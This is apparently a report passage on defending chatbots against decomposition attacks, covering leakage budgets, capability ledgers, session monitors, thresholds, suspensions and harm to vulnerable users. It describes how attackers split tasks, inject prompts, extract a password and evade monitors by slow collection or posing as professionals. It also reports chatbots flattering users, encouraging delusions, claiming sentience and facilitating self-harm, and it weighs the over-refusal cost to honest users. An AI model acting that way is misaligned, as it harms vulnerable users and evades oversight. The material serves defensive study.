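Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the user already knows. The database adds enough random noise to each answer that changing one person's record changes the probability of any particular answer by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.05, the probability changes by at most about 5%. A smaller ε means more noise and better privacy.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, describe two ways to add up the loss over k answers. The basic one gives a total of kε. The advanced one accepts a small probability δ that the loss will be greater, and gives:

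ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

When ε is small, the advanced total grows much more slowly than the basic total, kε. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01, the basic total is 100, while the advanced total is about 6.3 if δ is one in a million. But for 20 answers at ε = 0.05, the basic total is 1.0 and the advanced total is about 1.2, so the advanced formula doesn't help with a small budget.

Both results let an analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but they require the number of questions and the ε for each to be fixed in advance. In practice, analysts often keep asking questions until they find something. Rogers and colleagues therefore defined two tools. A privacy filter takes a limit on total privacy loss at the start and stops the analysis before the loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer reports an upper bound on the loss so far, with no preset limit.

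Adding up the ε of each answer provably works for both filters and odometers, even when the analyst chooses each question and its ε in response to earlier answers, but putting those values into the advanced composition formula does not. A filter can still achieve the formula's slow growth with slightly worse constants, while an odometer sometimes has to report a somewhat higher total. A chatbot budget is a kind of filter, and the result suggests that a plain sum is the safer way to run one.

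Databases have an advantage over chatbots, though, because their operators set ε by choosing how much noise to add. With ε = 0.05, the usual noise shifts a count by 20 on average, which hardly matters if the count is 3,000. A chatbot provider has to estimate how much a paragraph reveals, and has no obvious way to blur it so that it stays useful to an honest reader but not to an attacker.

### A bound on leakage over many answers

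Glukhov and colleagues carried this approach over to language models. Using their leakage measure, which tracks how far the answers move an attacker towards the correct answer to a forbidden question, they proved that:

leakage over k answers ≤ k × ε + D

- The left side is the average leakage over the random variation in the model's answers. It applies to the worst set of k questions and to every attacker the provider has allowed for.
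- k is the number of questions, including any that get a blank reply.
- ε is now the most that a single answer may leak on average.
- D is the dependence term. From the second answer onwards, it adds up how much each answer still tells someone about the earlier ones once the forbidden answer is known.

If the provider sets a total of 1.0, each answer may leak 0.05, and D is zero, the budget allows 1.0 ÷ 0.05 = 20 answers.

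D is zero if the forbidden answer is the only unknown fact that each answer depends on. Many real cases will not meet this condition. Suppose one reply says that the teacher lives above the bakery, and another says that the bakery is at number 14. To someone who doesn't know the town, neither reply alone reveals her house number, so k × ε could be close to zero. Together they reveal it completely, and all of that leakage falls under D. Decomposition attacks depend on answers that reveal little until someone combines them, so assuming that D is zero is probably least safe for these attacks.

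The theorem also assumes that the k questions are fixed in advance. In Glukhov and colleagues' own experiments, the attacker asked three questions, read the replies and then wrote three more. Their proof does not cover questions chosen in response to earlier replies, which the plain sum in differential privacy allows.

To keep each answer's average leakage below ε, they propose withholding answers at random, an idea borrowed from a method for protecting people who answer surveys. Let L be the most that an unfiltered answer could leak on average. The system returns the real answer with probability:

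t = min(ε/L, 1)

The system returns the real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. If the worst answer leaks 0.5 and ε is 0.05, then t is 0.1, and the user gets the real answer one time in ten. The blanks reveal nothing because the system chooses them at random. If it withheld only dangerous answers, the user could infer from a blank that the answer was dangerous.

Over 20 questions, the user gets two real answers on average, which together leak at most 1.0 if D is zero. This limits only the average, and about a third of users would get three or more real answers. An attacker who needs one particular answer could also ask for it 20 times, with an 88% chance of getting it at least once.

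#### What it costs harmless users

Honest users also have only a one-in-ten chance of getting a real answer, so if a blank is worth nothing to them, the mechanism reduces the expected usefulness of every answer it covers by 90%. Allowing more questions does not help. If the provider spreads the same total of 1.0 over 1,000 questions, ε falls to 0.001 and t to 0.002, and the user still gets only two real answers on average. A provider could restrict the mechanism to dangerous subjects, but it would then need a classifier to recognise them, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as that classifier.

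Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit for every mechanism that keeps each answer's leakage below ε, including any that might waste fewer answers. An honest user can learn at most ε, plus any information that is unrelated to the forbidden question or would steer an attacker towards a harmless conclusion. A doctor who needs exactly the forbidden fact can therefore learn hardly anything about it, though one with an unrelated question may lose little.

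### A record of the pieces already given

A capability ledger records which pieces of a known harmful task a user already has, instead of measuring information in general. Sun and colleagues start with a fixed catalogue of tasks and the pieces each one needs. Whenever the system releases an answer, it adds the pieces in that answer to the user's ledger. It refuses any answer that would give the user every piece of a task, because the user could then complete the task.

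Take a task that needs parts A, B and C:

| Request | Ledger before | Decision | Ledger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | answer | A |
| A, in different words | A | answer | A |
| B | A | answer | A, B |
| C | A, B | refuse | A, B |

No part is forbidden by itself, so a user who asks for C first will get it, and the system will later refuse whichever of A or B would complete the set. A request for B and C together would also fail if the user already had A. Rewording a question doesn't help as long as the system recognises which part the user is asking for.

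A counting budget differs from a ledger much as cardinal aggregation differs from data association. If a user collects two of the three pieces for each of 50 tasks, a budget counts 100 pieces, while the ledger shows that no task is complete. If another user collects all three pieces of one task, a budget of ten pieces would allow it, but the ledger would not.

Sun and colleagues tested ledgers on 91 programming tasks made up of 365 pieces. They collected 11,393 matched benign requests, which ask for the same pieces for harmless purposes. When a simulated defender could see exactly who would combine the answers, refusing the last piece needed to complete a task stopped every attack and blocked none of the benign requests. A single ledger shared by all users also stopped every attack, but it blocked about 22% of the benign requests in the main test. If Ana, Ben and Carl each ask for a different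 piece of the same three-piece task, the shared ledger makes the system refuse Carl, who asks last, although nobody has all three pieces.

The ledger blocked no harmless requests partly because the harmless users in the test never collect every piece of a protected task. Some real harmless users would, such as a security tester who may need all the parts of an attack on a client's network. Even a ledger that works perfectly will refuse the tester the last part.

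The system also has to recognise the pieces. Sun and colleagues found that five of eight scoring methods were good at telling a request for a listed piece from ordinary traffic, with AUCs from 0.97 to 0.99. Judging whether a set of requests completed a task was harder. A language model that judged this directly had an AUC of 0.76, and to catch every set that did complete a task, it also had to flag 48% of those that didn't. A ledger is sensible because the model only has to identify each piece, and ordinary software can check whether the set is complete. But identifying the exact piece is harder than noticing that a request concerns some listed task, and a single mislabelled piece can make a complete set look incomplete.

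### What the provider would have to measure

A natural objection to budgets is that nobody can measure harmful information in general. Researchers can use the leakage formula only if they have a forbidden question, a correct answer and an attacker whose beliefs they can read, but a plan to defraud someone may have no single correct answer. The formula works for multiple-choice questions about weapons, but Brown and colleagues consider the original test questions a poor proxy for misuse.

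Counting items is easier, but the count may have little to do with the harm. The US Army used to treat a list of its units as classified even though information about each unit was not. Ashby and colleagues point out that if the purpose was to hide the Army's fighting strength, a list of the combat units alone would reveal it. A user could collect the names of hundreds of support units and learn much less. They also report that some researchers considered rules based on the size of a collection "fundamentally unsound", and advise deciding exactly what needs protection before writing such a rule.

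This is a good reason not to run one budget for all harmful information, but a weaker argument against narrow budgets. A provider can define six kinds of personal detail and count how many it has disclosed about one private person. The count will be rough, since a street name reveals more than an employer, but giving more weight to more revealing details would help. Mishra and colleagues recommend their own disclosure measure mainly for businesses with organised records about employers and employees, where the software can identify the kind of detail. In open conversation, a budget would probably miss many of these details.

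The bound also depends on what attackers already know. Suppose two attackers each use up the full leakage budget of 1.0. One who started with a 25% chance of the right answer ends up about 83% sure, while one who started with a chance of one in 10,000 ends up only about 14% sure.

Glukhov and colleagues respond by taking the worst case over a collection of possible starting beliefs. This is a safeguard only if the collection includes the beliefs of the attackers who matter, and a larger collection makes the mechanism more restrictive. For example, if an attacker gives the right answer a 1% chance and could become certain of it after one reply, that reply would leak about 4.6. To keep the average leak at 0.05, the system would have to limit real answers to about one in 92 tries for every user.

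Differential privacy avoids this difficulty because it protects one person's record while letting users learn facts about the population. A provider worried about weapons wants to withhold the general facts themselves. Adding or removing one person's data would not make those facts less dangerous, so the privacy guarantee does not apply here.

### Tasks that are not on the list

A ledger covers only the tasks in its catalogue, so an attacker can choose a task that isn't listed. The provider may also have listed one route to a task and missed another. If A, B and C are enough to complete a task, but so are A and D, the catalogue needs both sets.

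That is a serious limit, though providers already have to decide which tasks their models should refuse. For a small number of very dangerous tasks, experts could list the main ways to carry them out and update the list as they learn of new ones. The list might be worth having even if it missed most lesser harms. It would also be dangerous if the wrong people got it, because a complete list of a weapon's pieces is close to instructions for making one.

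Refusals can also reveal some of this. If a chatbot answers questions about A and B but refuses an equally ordinary question about C, an attentive user may guess that the three belong together. Ashby and colleagues similarly worried that labeling a sensitive collection in a database could draw attention to its existence.

The ledger should also include what an attacker can easily get elsewhere. If C is in every textbook, refusing it after giving out A and B achieves nothing. The provider could instead enter C in every user's ledger from the start, then refuse whichever of A and B the user asks for second. This protects the task better but affects more harmless users, because completing the set now takes two ordinary requests instead of three. Marks and colleagues faced the same tradeoff when they had to protect a whole building because the staff list was published.

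### Long-standing users and patient attackers

A lifetime budget suits information that users can keep, but it treats long use as if it were misuse. Suppose a toxicologist has a lifetime budget of 20 answers and asks one question that counts against it each working day. After four weeks, she can get no more help with such questions for the rest of her career, while someone who opened an account yesterday still has all 20 answers.

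A budget that refills every month, like a bank's daily total, limits only how fast someone can collect answers. The toxicologist can continue, but so can an attacker, and someone who needs 60 answers has them all at the start of the third month. Ashby and colleagues made the same point about reviewing database logs, since a determined collector could avoid notice by gathering data slowly.

Some information loses its value over time. A list of failed circuits is useful only until engineers repair them, and a running club's timetable may change each season. A budget for such facts can reasonably refill once they are out of date. The justification is much weaker for a chemical procedure or a home address. If the system deletes either from its ledger of what it has told the user after 30 days, the ledger is wrong, because the attacker still has the information.

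It may be better to give professionals permission for a particular purpose. Ashby and colleagues describe a system in which a reviewer releases individual records from a classified database to people who show that they need them. It resembles a telephone operator who gives out one number after checking that the caller knows the employee's name and workplace. Sun and colleagues also suggest limited authorisation as one way around the weaknesses of ledgers. Under such a system, the security tester could get the last piece after proving that the client had agreed to the test.

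This would not work for every question, because someone has to review each application, which Ashby and colleagues warn becomes impractical when there are many requests. It also favours people with recognised employers over independent researchers and students, who may have equally good reasons to ask. These drawbacks are easier to accept for the last piece of a very dangerous task than for every question about chemistry.

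## Where to set the threshold and what to do when it is crossed

A session score has no effect until the provider chooses a threshold and decides what happens above it. Both choices depend on how rare harmful sessions are. Test sets usually don't reflect this rarity, because researchers fill them with attacks.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Assume that ten sessions in every million are harmful. This is only an assumption, and the true rate will differ between services and kinds of harm. If a provider ran Corll's software on a million sessions, and it kept its 90.8% recall and its 1.20% false positive rate per conversation, it would flag:

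- 10 × 0.908, or about 9 harmful sessions;
- 999,990 × 0.012, or about 12,000 harmless ones.

Only about one flagged session in 1,300 would be harmful. If harmful sessions were ten times as common as assumed, the share would still be about one in 130.

In the test, 81.5% of the flagged conversations were attacks, and Corll takes this as evidence that the software is specific enough for production. But attacks made up 5.5% of that test set, about 5,500 times the rate of ten per million assumed here. For half of all flagged sessions to be harmful at the assumed rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

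A more expensive second check is practical because it runs only on the flagged sessions. Suppose it recognises 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About eight harmful and 120 harmless sessions remain, so roughly one in 16 is harmful. Overall recall falls from 90.8% to 81.7%. If a person needs five minutes to read a session, the second check reduces the reading time from about 1,000 hours to 11.

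Mishra and colleagues estimate that checking a whole eight-turn session with GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.0003, which comes to less than $4 for the flagged sessions and $300 for all one million sessions. The delay of one to three seconds seems like a bigger obstacle than the cost.

The assumed 1% is too optimistic if both checks make the same mistakes. Corll's false positives came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do, and a model that reads the text should clear many of those.

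### Long sessions and heavy users

The filter in the earlier example wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, so a longer session is more likely to set off a false alarm. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless turns is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 4.9% for 50 turns and 18% for 200.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A filter that reacts to the names of chemicals may interrupt a chemistry teacher every week and never interrupt most people. False alarms then affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but they affect the same people repeatedly.

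A provider could raise the threshold as the session gets longer. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 1% over 50 turns requires a rate of about 0.02% per turn. But no one knows in advance how long a session will last, so the system has to divide the 1% as it goes. It could allow a false-alarm chance of 1% ÷ (t × (t + 1)) at turn t, which never adds up to more than 1%. Turn 1 gets 0.5% and turn 50 gets 0.0004%, so an attacker who chats for long enough could send almost anything without being flagged. A rising threshold is therefore safer for a sum of weak evidence than for a check that should catch an openly harmful message at any point.

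Another remedy is to count only how far a session's total exceeds the average for similar harmless sessions. The chemistry lesson from the earlier example totals 6.0 over forty turns. If chemistry sessions average 0.15 per turn, its excess is zero. The persistent attacker's eight turns total 2.4 against an expected 1.2, so the excess is 1.2. As with CUSUM, an attacker can exploit this method by posing as a chemistry teacher. It also doesn't suit a budget on information, because a private person's address is no safer when many users have received it.

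The provider could instead decide that a harmless user should have at most a 1% chance of being wrongly interrupted in a month. Someone who holds thirty 20-turn sessions in that time sends 600 messages, so the rate of wrongful interruptions per turn would have to be about 0.0017%. If each user's threshold adjusted to their own use, attackers could get a more lenient one by sending harmless messages. It seems better to set one threshold that keeps nearly everyone within the 1% limit, and accept that a few very heavy users will exceed it.

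### What each kind of mistake costs

An allowance for false alarms does not consider how bad it is to miss a harmful session. Let p be the probability that a session is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If acting always prevents the harm, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. The system should act when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

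If missing a request for help with spam is twice as bad as refusing a harmless request, the threshold is 33%. It falls to 0.01% if missing someone who is planning a deadly attack is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request.

No single threshold works for both spam and deadly attacks. At 0.01%, the system would refuse nearly everyone who wants help with a marketing email, since surely more than one in 10,000 of them is a spammer. At 33%, it would keep helping someone who is 30% likely to be planning a deadly attack. The provider needs a separate score and threshold for each kind of harm.

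A classifier's score is usually not the probability that this formula requires. Suppose half the sessions in the training data were harmful and the classifier gives a session 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only ten in a million real sessions are harmful, the correct odds are 9 to 99,999. That is a probability of about 0.009%, slightly below even the threshold for the deadly attack.

If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 0.0001%, which is below the assumed share of harmful sessions. Under the formula, the system should then refuse everyone before reading any messages. This result assumes that a refusal always prevents the harm, but an attacker may try again or go elsewhere. If a is the chance that acting prevents the harm, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + a × M). With a at 1%, the threshold in this example rises to 0.01%. Most of these quantities are guesses,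 so the formula is more useful for comparing harms and responses than for setting an exact threshold.

### Choosing the threshold on realistic traffic

A provider calibrates the detector by running it on sessions with known labels and using the results to choose a threshold, which therefore depends on the sessions used. Mishra and colleagues first set thresholds so that each of their two trained networks caught 90% of the harmful sessions in a generated test set with five types of attack. At those thresholds, the original network flagged 80% of 1,000 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the version trained to hide the type of attack flagged all of them.

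They therefore recommend first choosing a threshold that rarely flags ordinary chats, then measuring how many attacks it catches. With at most 5% of ordinary chats allowed to be flagged, the original network caught 64% of attacks. The other network caught every attack and flagged no ordinary chats.

This is a sensible procedure, but the perfect result is doubtful. Raising the threshold only from 0.476 to 0.492 took the network from flagging every ordinary chat to flagging none, so a slight change in traffic could bring the false alarms back. Reported recall also rose from 90% to 100%. A higher threshold can't catch more of the same attacks, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or describe different sessions. The same 1,000 chats were used to choose the threshold and to count false alarms. Even a fresh sample of 1,000 with no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of 0.3%,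 or 3,000 flagged sessions per million harmless ones.

Ordinary chats are also easy to classify correctly. A provider's test data has to include a realistic proportion of sessions from the toxicologists, security testers and novelists whose conversations most resemble attacks. It also has to include sessions much longer than eight turns.

Attackers will also try methods that are missing from the calibration data. In the earlier tests that excluded either split tasks or the collection of personal facts from training, Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold using the remaining attacks. The original network then flagged every harmless session paired with the missing type. A provider that skipped such a test would see only the good results on familiar attacks.

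### Catching a session in time

A flag counts fully toward recall even if it comes after the user has everything they wanted. Evaluations therefore also need to report time to detection, the number of turns before the system flags a harmful session. In one test by Mishra and colleagues with eight-turn sessions, the original network flagged harmful sessions an average of 1.8 turns before the end and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless ones. The other version flagged harmful sessions an average of 3.7 turns before the end but wrongly flagged 29.2% of harmless ones.

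The average turn of a monitor's first alarm can mislead if it leaves out the attacks that the monitor missed. *HRGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for relationship manipulation, calculates this average only from conversations that triggered an alarm. Suppose one monitor catches a tenth of attacks, all at turn 1, and another catches those at turn 1 and the remaining nine-tenths at turn 5. The averages are 1 and 4.6, so the far better monitor looks slower. The study also reports the share of all conversations that stop before the fifth reply, which avoids this problem.

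The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 tests when a harmful transcript is first flagged. It has about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, covering the split tasks from DecomposedHarm and also prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a first flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

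Each of the 17 monitor set-ups tested was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions. The table gives results for four of these set-ups with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The split tasks include sessions with and without added harmless requests.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: first flag in window | Injection: recall | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
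| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole history, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | – |
| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes that a model extracts from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor with the best recall on split tasks had the worst timing. It was also useless against injection, where no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. The timing scores are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same sessions they scored. Choosing them using separate sessions lowered Gemma's timing scores on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average.

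Nearly all the badly timed flags on split tasks were early, often at a preparatory step. This may not be a failure, because a provider would rather stop a session early if the harm is severe, and the limit on flagged harmless sessions already accounts for the burden on other users. But the evidence is weaker at that point, so an early flag is a better reason to look more closely at the session than to punish the user.

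The benchmark also has copies of harmful sessions in which the agent refuses. When it refused at the first harmful step, most monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions. The transcripts are generated, so the exact rates may differ for real agents. A refused request may still be evidence about the user, but it isn't evidence that the agent did harm. A provider that counts flags towards a suspension should therefore distinguish refused requests from harm the agent did.

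### Blocking the answer that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, try to identify a single turn rather than a window of turns. Their monitor, TurnGate, looks for the earliest answer that would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful task. After the chatbot drafts a reply, TurnGate checks it together with the whole conversation. It then either delivers the reply or replaces it with a refusal and ends the session.

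Reading the draft reply matters because the same question can be safe or dangerous depending on how the chatbot answers. A general explanation may not help an attack, while precise instructions may complete it. A monitor that sees only the user's messages can't tell which one the chatbot will give.

Like the cost formula, TurnGate's training sets separate penalties for false alarms, misses and early blocks. It rewards TurnGate for leaving a harmless session alone and for blocking an attack at the right turn. The penalty for an early block can shrink as the block gets closer to that turn. Under one version of the scoring, a block at turn 4 of an attack that would succeed at turn 8 earns half credit.

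For each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity, Shen and colleagues took 200 harmful goals and 200 harmless ones with similar technical vocabulary. They generated 20 conversations from each goal, 16,000 in all. An automated attacker kept asking questions until an evaluator judged that it had enough information.

| Monitor | Harmless sessions stopped | Attacks stopped at the right turn | Attacks stopped early | Attacks missed |
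|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything and the draft | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate missed far fewer attacks than GPT-5.2 with the same information and a similar false positive rate, so reading the draft was evidently not enough without training. Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20 percentage points, but about 13 of those points were attacks blocked too early, and only seven were attacks blocked at the right turn. Stopping one harmless session in six would be intolerable in ordinary use, but these harmless sessions were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate on real traffic should be lower.

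An attacker who could change approach after each block succeeded 26% of the time with five attempts, and about 68% with 25. TurnGate also did worse on a subject it wasn't trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks and stopped 26.1% of harmless chemistry sessions. When they trained it on chemistry, those rates were 11.8% and 2.6%. Since both error rates were higher without chemistry training, moving the threshold would have lowered one only by raising the other further.

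### Matching the response to the evidence

TurnGate can only deliver an answer or block it, but a provider has other options, and the cost formula gives each its own threshold. Suppose a harm is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. If a refusal would prevent it, the system should refuse when the probability of harm is above about 0.1%. A clarifying question might burden a harmless user a twentieth as much as a refusal and prevent only one harm in ten, which makes it worthwhile above 0.05%. If a wrongful suspension is as bad as 250 wrongful refusals, suspending the user is justified only above 20%, even if it would always prevent the harm.

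| Response | When the evidence justifies it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review by a stronger model | The score has risen but no single sign is clear | Adds delay and another reading of the conversation |
| Clarifying question | The user's purpose would change the decision | An attacker can lie |
| Less detailed answer | The details would complete a harmful task, whoever is asking | Honest professionals lose details they need |
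| Human review | The possible harm is serious and automated checks disagree | Slow, and a stranger reads a private conversation |
| Suspension | There is strong evidence of intent, or the user has repeatedly broken the rules | A mistake also cuts the user off from unrelated work |

Mishra and colleagues recommend a similar series of escalating steps. The system first warns the user and asks about their purpose, then adds a confirmation or identity check, then switches to a more cautious model, and ends the session only if the risk persists. Moving users to a less capable model, as Anthropic's biology safeguards did, is also milder than a refusal.

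Escalating responses step by step works badly when the next answer is the last piece an attacker needs. Ma and colleagues let a partly helpful answer through and raise the score for the following turn, reasoning that one such answer rarely completes a violation. That is reasonable for a conversation that escalates, but if the user already has every other piece, the system has to withhold the answer at once.

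Users are more likely to accept any of these responses if they can find out why it happened. Mishra and colleagues propose a "decision certificate" for each response, which lists the measurements that contributed most and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation. It leaves out the threshold so that an attacker cannot use the explanation to stay below it.

### Ending a session after several flags

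A provider can also tolerate a few flags before it ends the session. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using 279,675 prompts from an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The strongest defence combined a search for forbidden words, a second model that checked each exchange, and strict instructions to the chatbot. In the version with a general-purpose chatbot, players who beat this defence needed an average of 42 prompts when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 87 on GPT-4. They usually failed many times first, so the defence had many failures to count.

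Pfister and colleagues then reran the earlier prompts from sessions in which the winning prompt had got past every defence. Ending the session at the third flag from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks. But the players had no reason to avoid flags. Someone who knew the rule could have chosen their attempts more carefully or started a new session after two flags.

To estimate the cost to harmless users, the researchers calculate how likely a session is to collect that many false alarms, treating each prompt as independent. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26.3% of borderline ones, such as questions about codes or how to protect a password. For a session of 20 prompts, their formula gives:

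| Session ends at | Harmless sessions ended, ordinary prompts | Harmless sessions ended, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The first flag | 32% | 99.8% |
| The third flag | 0.6% | 93% |
| The fifth flag | less than 0.01% | 64% |

Waiting for a third flag before ending a session protects most people almost completely, but it does very little for someone who answers IT support questions all day. The borderline figures come from only about 60 prompts, which the researchers wrote to trigger the defences, so the figures are close to a worst case. But the strict instructions also made the chatbot's answers shorter without making it refuse anything, a drawback that a count of ended sessions does not include.

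### Suspended accounts and appeals

Penalties on a whole account need the strongest evidence, since they outlast the session. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, warn that people who break its rules or get around its safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. OpenAI also promises privacy safeguards and clear review processes when it monitors use. People who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations can lead to permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. Escalating penalties make sense for these requests because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep making them.

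Cybersecurity is harder, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI suspended a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after they used its services to analyse the software in their own Samsung television. The researcher lost access to about $500 of credit. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologised, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Before that, an OpenAI employee had said publicly that the company never banned reverse engineering and that the boundary was hard to draw.

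A few days after the apology, many users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. Many of the accounts had reportedly been shared or used to resell access, but some users said theirs were only for personal use. Users normally appeal through a link in the notification email, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), but many of those who complained said they had received no email. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reported that others had their appeals rejected within minutes. One of the closed accounts belonged to a user in OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists.

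OpenAI had not explained the closures by 8 November, so we can't tell from these complaints how many were mistakes or whether any were related to users' conversations. Still, verified access protects a professional only if the system that suspends accounts checks for it. Providers also need enough staff to handle appeals. If a provider with 100 million users wrongly suspended one in 10,000 each year, 10,000 people would have grounds to appeal. Successful appeals would give the provider a minimum false positive rate per user, but the true rate would be higher because some people give up or never learn how to appeal.

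## When the user is the person at risk

A conversation can also harm the user when nobody is trying to get past a filter. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when she came in, and wonders whether they are reading her messages. The chatbot replies that this would upset anyone. A few days later she asks how to stop them, and it explains her phone's privacy settings. By the third week she has stopped speaking to people at work, and the chatbot writes a resignation letter at her request. Every reply is kind and permitted, but the chatbot never asks why she thinks her colleagues are reading her messages.

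### What builds up

Over the three weeks, her fear grows and the model agrees with her more, because its earlier sympathetic replies shape each new one. By advising her on how to stop the colleagues from reading her messages, the model also treats a guess as fact.

No single answer marks the point where the conversation becomes dangerous. In a decomposition attack, a monitor can look for the answer that completes the harmful task, but writing a resignation letter for a user at risk doesn't complete one. A provider can forbid its model to encourage suicide, but it can hardly forbid sympathy or advice on privacy settings. The conversation may not even meet Mishra and colleagues' definition of accumulated risk, which requires a policy violation, unless the provider has a rule about how its model should treat someone in this state.

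In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed a real case that lasted nearly a month and ran to over a million words. ChatGPT encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, to believe he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, so counting the flags might have revealed the pattern.

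*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. A good per-turn check should catch those replies, but it would probably pass most of the flattery around them.

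Newer models also give worrying replies more often than forbidden ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real transcripts from 18 such users, cutting each transcript off after a user's message and scoring the model's next reply. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in less than 1% of replies, but 15.6% of the replies scored for delusional behaviour showed it, for example by endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience.

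Longer histories made the replies worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The two groups may not be fully comparable, because only messages late in a long conversation have 350 before them. In a separate analysis that controlled for how often the original chatbot had already behaved the same way, each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, so the chatbot's earlier behaviour seems to explain only part of the effect.

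### Counting risk factors in the model's replies

Harm depends on facts about the user that a provider can't see. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore look for eight behaviours in the model's replies that could contribute to harm. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it urges the user to stay in the conversation for the model's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user violate someone's privacy.

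A classifier that uses little compute screens each reply, and a language model checks the flagged ones. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the system's detections were correct and it found 76% of the behaviours, averaged across the eight types of behaviour.

The researchers ran this system on 6,237 assistant replies from 705 conversations in the DelusionEval data. It flagged 14.9% of them, compared with 1.5% in a random sample of WildChat. Detections also clustered in adjacent replies. After a reply in which the model urged the user to stay, the next reply did so 7.3 times as often as the average reply. For claims of emotion, the ratio was 3.6, the lowest of the seven behaviours common enough to measure.

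Akpinar and colleagues warn that one detection is not evidence of harm. If detections were independent and occurred at the WildChat rate, about 26% of ordinary conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one, but only about 0.3% would contain three or more. It therefore makes sense to wait for repeated detections.

But detections can also cluster in harmless conversations. In chats from Replika, a companion app, the language model working alone flagged 26.7% of replies as claims to have a body. About three-quarters of those replies contained role-play stage directions, such as a hug described between asterisks.

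Clustering doesn't show that conversations get worse, either. Suppose one conversation in ten features a character who claims feelings in 40% of replies from start to finish, and the other nine contain no such claims. The rate after any such claim is then 40%, ten times the overall rate of 4%, even though no conversation escalated. To establish a spiral, researchers would have to show that the rate rises within conversations and that users fare worse when it does.

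### Finding the turn where risk begins

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system that changes the chatbot's reply instead of blocking it. Most of them work for the health company Sword Health. The system has three stages:

1. A classifier reads each user message together with all earlier turns and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others.
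2. A second model checks flagged messages, to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events.
3. If the second model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot clinical guidance on how to respond.

A language model played patients based on real accounts of mental health problems, and five psychologists labelled the conversations. The guidance raised the estimated share of proper responses to risk from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The system detected risk in 92% of risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones.

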